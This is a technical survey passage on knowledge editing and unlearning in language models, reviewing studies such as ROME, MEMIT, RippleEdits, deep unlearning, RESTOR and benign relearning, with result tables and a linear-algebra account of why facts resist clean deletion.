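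The first row is the most worrying because the edit should not have affected these answers. GPT-2 XL answered all of these questions correctly before a ROME edit, but little more than a third of them afterward. In Meng and colleagues' test of other subjects, the same model preferred the correct object in 78.1% of cases before editing and 75.4% after. This contrast is consistent with an edit that adds δ in full to its own subject and only slightly to others. However, the tests were scored differently. Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities of two objects, while Cohen and colleagues required the model to generate the right one.

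Edits carried over well to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting. These names have different tokens, so the model probably maps them to similar keys before the edited layer.

The logical consequences of an edit were harder to get right for popular entities. After edits with ROME, GPT-J scored 53.8% on these consequences for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because a popular entity has more related facts to update.

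They also classified samples of 200 failures. When Llama 7B failed after a ROME edit, it gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases, something like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. Wrong answers about an edit's consequences are therefore often a sign that the edit damaged the model, and not just that the old fact survived.

### One-to-many facts in medicine

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, compared one-to-one facts with one-to-many facts, such as the association of hypertension with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. They took about 100,000 triples from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted the medical articles that mention both the subject and the object of each triple. Of the rare facts, meaning those with fewer than ten such articles, 90.4% were one-to-many.

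They edited the facts into several models, including BioMedLM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on medical text. Before editing, BioMedLM's accuracy on rare facts was 42.2% higher for one-to-one relations than for one-to-many ones. After editing with ROME, the difference was 16.4%.

Part of the original difference comes from the scoring. Yi and colleagues accept only the object in the given triple, so "stroke" counts as wrong if that object is "heart disease". An edit specifies which of the correct objects the test accepts, and this alone should reduce the difference.

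The remaining 16.4% is more interesting, because the model now has a target object for every question. For rare facts, ROME succeeded 98.0% of the time on the wording used for the edit but only 68.4% on paraphrases, possibly because the model again ranks another correct object first when the wording changes. That can't happen when there is only one correct object. Yi and colleagues didn't test this explanation or check whether the model could still produce the other correct objects, so their results show that one-to-many facts are harder to insert, but not that inserting one object removes the others.

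### Editing through the relation

ROME uses the subject as its key, but the same formula works with any key. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) uses the relation instead. If a model represented the relation and the subject separately and applied one to the other, the two kinds of edit should have different side effects. A change to Poland's vector should affect other questions about Poland, while a change keyed to "capital of" should affect other countries, and might also make Kraków the capital of France, unless the key at those words also contained information about the subject.

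Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, edited facts in both ways and tested each edit from both sides. These are the success rates:

| Model and method | Edit the relation, test the relation | Edit the relation, test the entity | Edit the entity, test the entity | Edit the entity, test the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 27.9% | 99.9% | 96.1% |
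| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 91.4% | 24.2% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100.0% | 31.0% | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 100.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 92.4% |

Entity edits mostly carried over to the relation test, although less reliably with rephrased prompts (about 75%). Relation edits mostly didn't carry over to the entity test. Wei and colleagues had expected the two kinds of edit to be equivalent because both change the same triple. They conclude that models store entities and relations separately.

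The results count against the idea that a model stores each triple as a single unit, but separate storage doesn't by itself explain why the transfer works so much better in one direction. An edit at the subject's token may still work when a question words the relation differently, while an edit at the relation's words may depend on that wording. This is hard to check because the study doesn't specify how the two sets of test prompts differ. It also reports no results for other subjects, where a separately stored relation would be easiest to see.

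A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a fact is stored. In GPT-J, ROME worked almost perfectly on its own test with either key. When Wei and colleagues added noise to the relation words in 1,207 facts and restored parts of the model, attention in the middle and upper layers mattered as well as the feed-forward parts. Yet changing only feed-forward weights was enough to control the answer. This fits the earlier caution that a successful intervention may not use the model's normal route.

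### Damage to the geometry of related facts

An edit can also disturb the arrangement of many entities at once. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on 2,048 artificial entities arranged in three separate circular orders. In each order, eight relations link an entity to its neighbours one to four places away in either direction. The model recalled 94–99% of the facts, depending on the order, and could infer facts it had not seen. Its internal vectors for the entities formed a ring.

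Every relation here is one-to-one, which avoids the problem of several correct objects, but the relations constrain one another. If an edit changes only an entity's next neighbour, no position on the ring fits both the new fact and the old ones.

To measure the damage, Nishi and colleagues compared the distances between all pairs of entities before and after an edit:

R = ‖D′ − D‖ / ‖D‖

D is the matrix of distances before the edit, D′ is the matrix after it, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of D's squared entries. With ROME, R depended strongly on how far apart the old and new objects were. The results in the table are for an order that contained no edited facts.

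| Places between old and new object | Distortion R | Change in recall, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 20.8 | −66.7 |
| 3 | 25.3 | −75.5 |
| 4 | 27.3 | −75.4 |

Inconsistency can't be the only cause. Nishi and colleagues also corrected facts the model had learned wrongly, which should have made its knowledge more consistent. Recall still fell by about 22 points on average, both in the edited order and in the other two.

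Across these corrections, distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.905), but a large change to the weights could cause both the distortion and the errors. Nishi and colleagues argue that varying the distance of an edit comes close to manipulating the geometry itself, though they don't claim a formal proof. A more distant object probably also requires a larger δ, so this experiment doesn't show whether the errors come from the distortion or from the size of the weight change.

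A two-layer model with thousands of similar entities is also unusually fragile, since the entities' keys are likely to overlap. GPT-J lost only about 4 points on other subjects after a ROME edit. In a more realistic test, Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to Llama 3 8B's facts about the order of the months, such as which month comes eight months after January. The ring formed by the month vectors became more distorted as they moved the answers further from the truth, and the model's score on a general reasoning test gradually fell. So the effect isn't confined to toy models, but 36 contradictory edits about 12 months are much more disruptive than one ordinary correction.

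### Why edits fail to spread

The editing method clearly explains some of these failures, but it can't be the whole explanation. ROME's key depends on the subject, its loss concerns one object, and δ affects every question about the subject. Fine-tuning doesn't use the subject's name as a key, yet Llama 3 still answered only 0.3% of BAKE's open reverse questions after fine-tuning.

The model can reverse a fact that is given in the prompt, since IKE reached 51.8% this way. In RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues also put the fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", and on average this beat ROME by 29 points in Llama 7B. Attention can start from either name when the fact is in the prompt, whereas the model has to reach a fact in its weights through whatever cue it learned.

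This points to the training data, as did the experiments on the reversal curse. Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, which estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. When the prompt contained A and the answer was B, examples that mentioned A before B had far more influence than examples that mentioned B before A. If a model learned a fact in one direction, there is then no reason to expect an edit in that direction to affect the other. Kim and colleagues found that edits spread only in models with bilinear structure, which also suggests that an edit's effects depend on what the model has learned as well as on how it is edited.

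If the two directions are separate, the practical solution is to edit both. *OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this using a knowledge graph. When a relation is reversible, the system writes the inverse fact into both the graph and the model. It also removes an earlier edit that conflicts with the new one. The table shows accuracy on reverse questions in GPT-J for false facts about two groups of people. GRACE stores edits outside the model's original weights.

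| Method | American politicians | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 23.5% | 56.1% |
| MEMIT | 58.1% | 66.5% |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| GRACE | 0% | 0% |
| OneEdit with GRACE | 95.0% | 99.1% |

The system inserts the answer to the reverse question directly, so the improvement doesn't mean that the model has learned to reverse facts. ROME's scores are far above the 2.8% it reached in GPT-J on BAKE, so the two tests evidently differ in difficulty. Writing the inverse is straightforward only when it has one object. If an edit gives a book a new author, the inverse edit should add the book to the author's other books, not replace them.

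Another objection is that researchers haven't agreed on what an edit should change. Nishi and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2024), who argue that editing lacks a clear standard for how a model should revise its beliefs. Suppose someone edits a model to say that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, was basketball's most valuable player in 1998. It isn't obvious whether the model should also conclude that Jordan's team missed the finals, or that Miller played for it. Benchmark designers have to choose rules for such cases. Under BAKE's rules, for example, a model that accepts Paris as the capital of England should no longer treat London as the capital.

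This objection casts doubt on some of the scores for logical consequences, especially those for false edits about well-known people, but it doesn't apply to the clearer failures. Adding a sibling gives no reason to change a person's mother, and correcting one error shouldn't make thousands of other answers worse.

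## What remains after a fact is unlearned

People want models to unlearn facts that are private, dangerous or copyrighted. Unlike editing, unlearning doesn't insert a new answer, so a model that stops giving the old one may still store the fact in another form. Three outcomes are easy to confuse, and a model can show all three at once.

| Outcome | Test that detects it | What the test leaves open |
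|---|---|---|
| The model suppresses the answer | Ask for the fact directly and in other words | Whether anything remains behind the suppression |
| The answer follows from other facts | Ask for those facts and check what follows, or ask reverse and multi-step questions | Whether the model would make the inference itself |
| The answer is still readable inside the model | Train a decoder on internal vectors and try it on new questions | Whether the model uses this information |

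Another test is to train the model a little more on text that neither contains nor implies the answer. If the model then gives the answer again, some information about the fact was still in the weights.

### The choice that a shared map forces

The affine approximation o ≈ Ws + b suggests why a fact is hard to delete cleanly, although this is an inference and not an experimental result. To stop the "capital" relation from mapping Poland to Warsaw, one can change either the map (W and b) or Poland's vector (s).

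Changing the map by ΔW and Δb shifts every subject's result by ΔWs + Δb, which should be zero for every subject except Poland. Many such changes are possible with about 200 countries and thousands of coordinates. But for a relation like "born in", if the other subjects include d + 1 people whose vectors don't all lie in one hyperplane, where d is the number of coordinates, any change to the map shifts the result for at least one of them. Small shifts may still leave the top token the same. A map that extracts a general property, such as "country of", may also serve several relations.

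Changing the subject's vector by Δs shifts the result of every other relation r by WᵣΔs, so a direction is safe only if all the other maps send it to zero. A map of rank ρ sends d − ρ dimensions to zero, and each further map removes at most ρ of those. With k other relations, the number of safe dimensions is therefore at least

d − kρ

when that number is positive. For d = 4,096, k = 30 and ρ = 100, it is 4,096 − 3,000 = 1,096. With 41 relations the guarantee disappears, although maps that read the same directions may still leave some room. A higher rank has the same effect. The best edits of Hernandez and colleagues used about 170 directions for relations with many objects, and 30 maps of that rank would need 5,100. For a translation, W is the identity and has full rank, so a single other relation leaves no safe direction.

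The change must also affect the target relation, and most safe directions don't. If the target's map W₀ has rank 100 too, at most 100 of the safe dimensions can alter its result. There are none if W₀ reads only directions that the other maps also read. In that case W₀ is a combination of the other maps:

W₀s = A₁W₁s + … + AₖWₖs

for some matrices A₁ to Aₖ. Suppose a subject has coordinates x and y, the target relation reads x, and two other relations read y and x + y. Nobody can change x while keeping both y and x + y. But anyone who knows y and x + y can subtract one from the other and get x. Under the affine approximation, then, a fact that can't be removed without side effects is one that the subject's other facts already determine.

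ROME's rank-one edit in effect changes the subject's vector. A language model can also unlearn a fact without changing that vector, because its non-linear layers can suppress the answer for just one pair of subject and relation. An affine map should then still recover the answer from the subject's vector, as predicted earlier.

### Deducing a deleted fact

Some facts also follow from others by logical rules. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) calls a fact deeply unlearned if it no longer follows from the facts that the model retains. In the paper's example, the fact to be unlearned is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If only this fact is deleted, it can still be deduced from the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father.

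A minimal deletion set contains the target and just enough other facts to block every deduction of it. There are often several such sets, because breaking either of the two facts about Xavier is enough. If U is everything that a method deleted and U* is a minimal set, then

recall = max |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

where the maximum is over all minimal sets. Accuracy is the share of facts outside the chosen set that the model still knows. Recall is a demanding measure, because any deletion that blocks every deduction contains at least one whole minimal set. A recall of 0.9 therefore means that the target still follows from what is left.

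Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 400 family facts and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules linking the family facts. They then tried to delete 55 family facts, one at a time, with four methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the answer less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but makes smaller updates as the answer becomes less likely. The task vector method trains a copy of the model intensively on the fact, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. "Who's Harry Potter" also uses such a copy, but lowers the probability of the tokens that the copy predicts more strongly than the original does. The table shows accuracy on other facts once recall reached 0.8.

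| Method | GPT-2 XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 66% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| NPO | 53% | 41% | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 56% | 56% | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 13% | 21% | 7% | 19% |

Even the best result lost 23% of the other facts without completely deleting the target fact. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss of other facts, so the damage comes from trying to remove the supporting facts as well, of which there can be more than ten. Most of the damage is to similar facts. In the two Llama models, accuracy after gradient ascent stayed above 80% for biographical facts but fell to about 60% for family relationships.

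The test questions name both people and ask how they are related, as in "Who is Quentin Perry to Richard Perry?", so the model never has to recall a name. The results therefore provide little evidence about maps from a subject to an object. They also show that the premises of a deduction survive, but not that the model would draw the conclusion. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to real-world facts, takes into account how confident the model is in each, and uses other language models to judge whether the target follows from them. Judged this way, unlearning methods are again often less effective than they appear.

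### Reverse and multi-step questions

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested deletion of Wikidata facts with several kinds of question. They used only direct questions to train the models to forget, and kept reworded, reverse and multi-step questions for the test. A forgetting score of 1 means that the model's answers share no words with the correct ones. The retention score measures the same overlap for other facts about the same subjects, using only facts whose objects are more than three steps from the deleted object in the knowledge graph. A higher retention score means that the model keeps more of these facts.

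| Model and method | Forgetting, direct | Forgetting, reverse | Forgetting, multi-step | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
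| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 0.992 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Mistral's score on reverse facts was 0.364 before gradient ascent and 0.322 after, so the later score alone does not show that the training removed any of them. On direct questions, the same training raised the score from 0.253 to 0.985. NPO produced a similar gap between direct and reverse questions in Llama. We would expect this gap from the reversal curse, because a model that learned the two directions separately can lose one and keep the other. In Mistral, however, NPO also weakened the reverse facts considerably.

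NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, combines NPO with continued training on ten neighbouring facts for each deleted one. It forgets the most in nearly every column and does little harm to retained facts. But the overlap measure has weaknesses. Unrelated text also gets a perfect forgetting score, and retention scores mostly rose after unlearning. It is very unlikely that the models learned more about the retained facts, but they may have changed how they phrase answers.

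The multi-step questions also differ from the deductions that Wu and colleagues studied, because they use the deleted fact as a step instead of deriving it from other facts. For example, answering "Which physicist who developed relativity won a Nobel Prize?" requires the deleted fact that Einstein won the prize. A model can fail such questions and still retain everything needed to deduce the deleted fact. NEDS may make this more likely, since the neighbouring facts it protects can be the ones that support the deduction. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) combines multi-step questions with attempts to recover forgotten facts, using six unlearning methods on three models. The facts were often easy to recover, sometimes more so with multi-step questions than with direct ones.

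### Severing the supporting facts

If supporting facts keep a deleted fact within reach, one solution is to find them and delete some of them as well. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, describe a method that does this in three stages:

1. Search. The method asks the model for facts about the subject, follows the entities it mentions, and records paths that lead to the object. It also decodes names from the model's middle layers that don't appear in its responses.
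2. Select. Another language model discards paths that don't support the target. The method then measures how confident the original model is in each fact on the remaining paths, and drops paths with facts that the model doesn't know.
3. Sever. The method chooses facts so that every remaining path loses at least one, at the lowest total cost, where the cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it. An ordinary unlearning method then deletes these facts and the target.

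Suppose the fact to be unlearned is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. It can still be deduced by two paths, one through their father, Arthur, and one through their mother, Molly. If the model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.8 in Arthur's two links and 0.7 and 0.9 in Molly's, deleting the 0.8 and 0.7 links breaks both paths while removing the least total confidence, 1.5. Deleting all four links would remove 3.3.

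Wang and colleagues tested this on facts from the Harry Potter books. For each of two models, they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. A path's confidence is that of its weakest fact, and a path counts as broken if the model gets any of its facts wrong. The path score in the table is the average share of confidence that these paths lost. The other columns show how many answers about nearby facts stayed the same. All results are for gradient ascent.

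| Facts deleted | Path score, Qwen3.5 27B | Nearby facts, Qwen3.5 27B | Path score, Gemma 4 31B | Nearby facts, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 88.5% | 0.552 | 88.8% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 70.7% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.926 | 74.5% | 0.690 | 90.5% |

Gemma's perfect score in the second row is meaningless, because its score on a general reasoning test also fell to zero. The minimum cut avoided this collapse but left a lot of support in place. It worked better in Qwen, but preserved only slightly more of the nearby facts than deleting everything did.

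Surprisingly, deleting the targets alone weakened the supporting paths a great deal, as the first row shows. Deletion evidently spreads to related facts, and some targets may also lie on one another's paths. The cut does more damage than the table shows, because the count of nearby facts leaves out all supporting facts. For example, if the model loses the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father, as intended, that loss isn't counted as damage.

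The method also gets weaker as the list of targets grows. In Qwen, the path score averaged over five unlearning methods fell from 0.991 for 50 targets to 0.729 for 200. An incomplete search for paths may explain part of the drop. In Gemma, decoding names from the middle layers raised the share of targets with at least one supporting path from 76% to 93%, so a search based on the model's responses alone had missed many paths.

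### Answers that internal vectors still contain

A 2026 paper with the same title as that of Wei and colleagues looks for the deleted answers themselves in a model's internal vectors. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, begin with a simple reason why output and content can come apart. Suppose that the output matrix U maps some direction v to the same number λ for every token. Adding any multiple c of v to the final vector x then changes nothing, because softmax ignores a constant that it adds to every score:

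softmax(U(x + cv)) = softmax(Ux + cλ·1) = softmax(Ux)

Here 1 is a vector of ones. If c were 1 for Warsaw and −1 for Kraków, a decoder could read the answer from the vector even though the output did not reveal it. An ordinary output layer has far more tokens than coordinates, so it is unlikely to have a direction that meets the condition exactly, but a small violation changes the output only slightly. The argument proves that such concealment is possible, but it does not show that unlearning methods cause it.

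Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for remaining knowledge by training a decoder, a new output layer, on the vectors at each layer of an unlearned model. They used some of the forgotten questions for training and the rest for testing. One test question about a news article had the answer 2005. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28, three layers before the last, gave 2005. That layer's decoder also gave 2005 after unlearning with two other methods. Across three benchmarks, the decoders recovered a substantial amount of supposedly forgotten content.

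Whether unlearning appears to have worked depends on the kind of decoder used to test it. RMU, an unlearning method that moves internal vectors away from their original values, had passed an earlier test with linear classifiers and multiple-choice questions, but decoders that generate free text still detected severe leakage. A decoder trained on other answers from the same articles may guess correctly even if the fact is gone, so the fairest comparison is with the same decoder on a model that was never trained on those articles. Decoders applied at the answer's position also don't show whether the subject's vector still contains the object. Applying an affine map fitted on other subjects to that vector would test this more directly.

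Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose training the model against decoders at several layers at once, so that the decoders can no longer extract the answers. In the news example, neither the output nor the decoder gave the right year after this training. Erasure was still far from complete, but after brief retraining on part of the forgotten text, the model recovered 19% less knowledge of the articles than one unlearned with SAM, a method meant to resist such retraining.

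### False facts that spread by relation

Unlearning can also aim to restore what a model knew before bad data changed it. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RESTOR* with Llama 3 8B, which knew about 66% of a set of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They trained the model on passages containing false facts about these people, then tried to make it unlearn the passages without showing it the correct facts again.

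The false facts affected more than their own subjects. In one experiment, Rezaei and colleagues corrupted facts about only 25 of the people.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 25 people with false facts | 66.3% | 48.7% |
| 25 people without false facts | 65.0% | 50.3% |

The second group lost 14.7 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for the first. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that the corruption acts mainly on relations rather than on particular pairs of subject and relation. Under the affine approximation, the training seems to have changed the shared map more than the subjects' vectors. A shift in the added vector b would be enough to lower both groups' scores, since it would make some answers more likely for every subject. Consistent with this, corrupted models gave "musician" as the occupation of both Nelson Mandela and Aaron Burr. But general damage from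 training on implausible text could also lower both scores, and these figures don't separate the two explanations.

The next table covers the facts that the original model got right and a corrupted model got wrong. Each corrupting passage mixed five false facts with twenty unrelated true ones. The KL method pushes the model's predictions on these passages away from those of the corrupted model.

| Method | Right answer returns | New wrong answer | False answer stays |
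|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

A test that asks only whether the false answer has gone would rate NPO and gradient ascent as similar. Their loss functions suggest why they differ. Gradient ascent pushes the logarithm of the unwanted probability down with constant force. NPO's force, relative to that, is

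2q / (1 + q), where q = (P / P₀)^β

P₀ is the false answer's probability before unlearning, and P is its current probability. NPO and gradient ascent start with equal force. With β = 0.1, the value Wu and colleagues used, NPO's force falls to 77% of gradient ascent's when the answer is a hundred times less likely than before unlearning, and to 40% when it is a million times less likely. Gradient ascent is therefore more likely than NPO to keep damaging the model after the false answer is gone.

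NPO's success means the correct answers were still in the model while it was giving false ones. Recovery worked best for relations on which the model had originally been accurate, such as citizenship, and often failed for causes of death and awards. Both the corruption and the unlearning changed the model only through small low-rank additions to its weights, which probably makes the original state easier to restore. In a harsher test, Rezaei and colleagues corrupted the model with Wikipedia passages in which the names of five of the people replaced other names. Accuracy on the five fell from 67% to 31%, and no method raised it above 33%.

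### Deleted facts that return

Further training can restore facts that a model has unlearned. In *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) studied this problem in knowledge graph embeddings. They deleted 10% of the training facts from TransE, TransH and RotatE models, then continued training on other true facts. Because facts in a graph predict one another, even a model that never saw the deleted facts will come to rank some of them highly. They therefore gave the same further training to a model retrained from scratch without the deleted facts, and counted only the recovery beyond that model's own.

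After deletion with the existing method GraphDPO, this excess for TransE on FB15k-237 was 76% of the gap in ranking scores between the original and the retrained model. After deletion with ZeroFisher, another existing method, it was 129%.

Deleted facts return because relations that share a subject conflict. To delete (Poland, capital, Warsaw), a method moves the vectors of Poland and Warsaw, which also increases the errors of other true facts about them. Further training reduces those errors by moving the vectors back, which restores the deleted fact. This conflict is unavoidable in TransE because moving an entity's vector in any direction affects every fact about that entity.

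Fazel and colleagues confirmed where the recovery happens by building hybrid models, each combining one group of vectors from after the further training with the rest from before it. The vectors of entities in the deleted facts reproduced 95–105% of the recovery, while relation vectors reproduced at most 5.4% in the models with deletions. The contrast is less striking because the first group contained 11,412 of the 14,541 entities. Their method predicts how further training will move the entity vectors and makes the deletion hold after that movement. On FB15k-237, it reduced the excess recovery by 46–63% compared with GraphDPO.

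Deleted facts also return in language models, but apparently in a different way. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 7B forget ten invented authors, including their full names. They then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. The first covered other details about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second consisted of questions about other authors' full names, in the same format as the forgotten questions.

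With all three unlearning methods, questions about other authors' names restored forgotten names better than questions about the same authors did. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about other authors' names restored forgotten names within a few training steps, while the questions about the same authors restored nothing however long the training lasted. If recovery depended on the subject, as in TransE, the questions about the same authors should have worked better. Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the shared sentence structure. They also found that rewording the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning made the deletion last longer.

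The experiment doesn't isolate sentence structure, though, because the more effective questions also share the relation "full name" and its direction with the forgotten ones. The forgotten questions describe an author and ask for the name, whereas the training questions about the same authors supply the name. Given the reversal curse, training on questions that supply the name might not restore the forgotten direction even if the subject mattered. Plausibly, unlearning had suppressed the model's answers to name questions in general, and training on other authors removed the suppression. This would also fit the spread of false facts by relation.

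Further training may therefore restore a deleted fact in a language model in the same general way, as it repairs the deletion's side effects. The finding that recovery happens through the entity vectors does not transfer directly. TransE stores a separate vector for each entity, which training can move on its own. A language model computes its subject representations from weights that all subjects share, so training on one author can change its answers about another.
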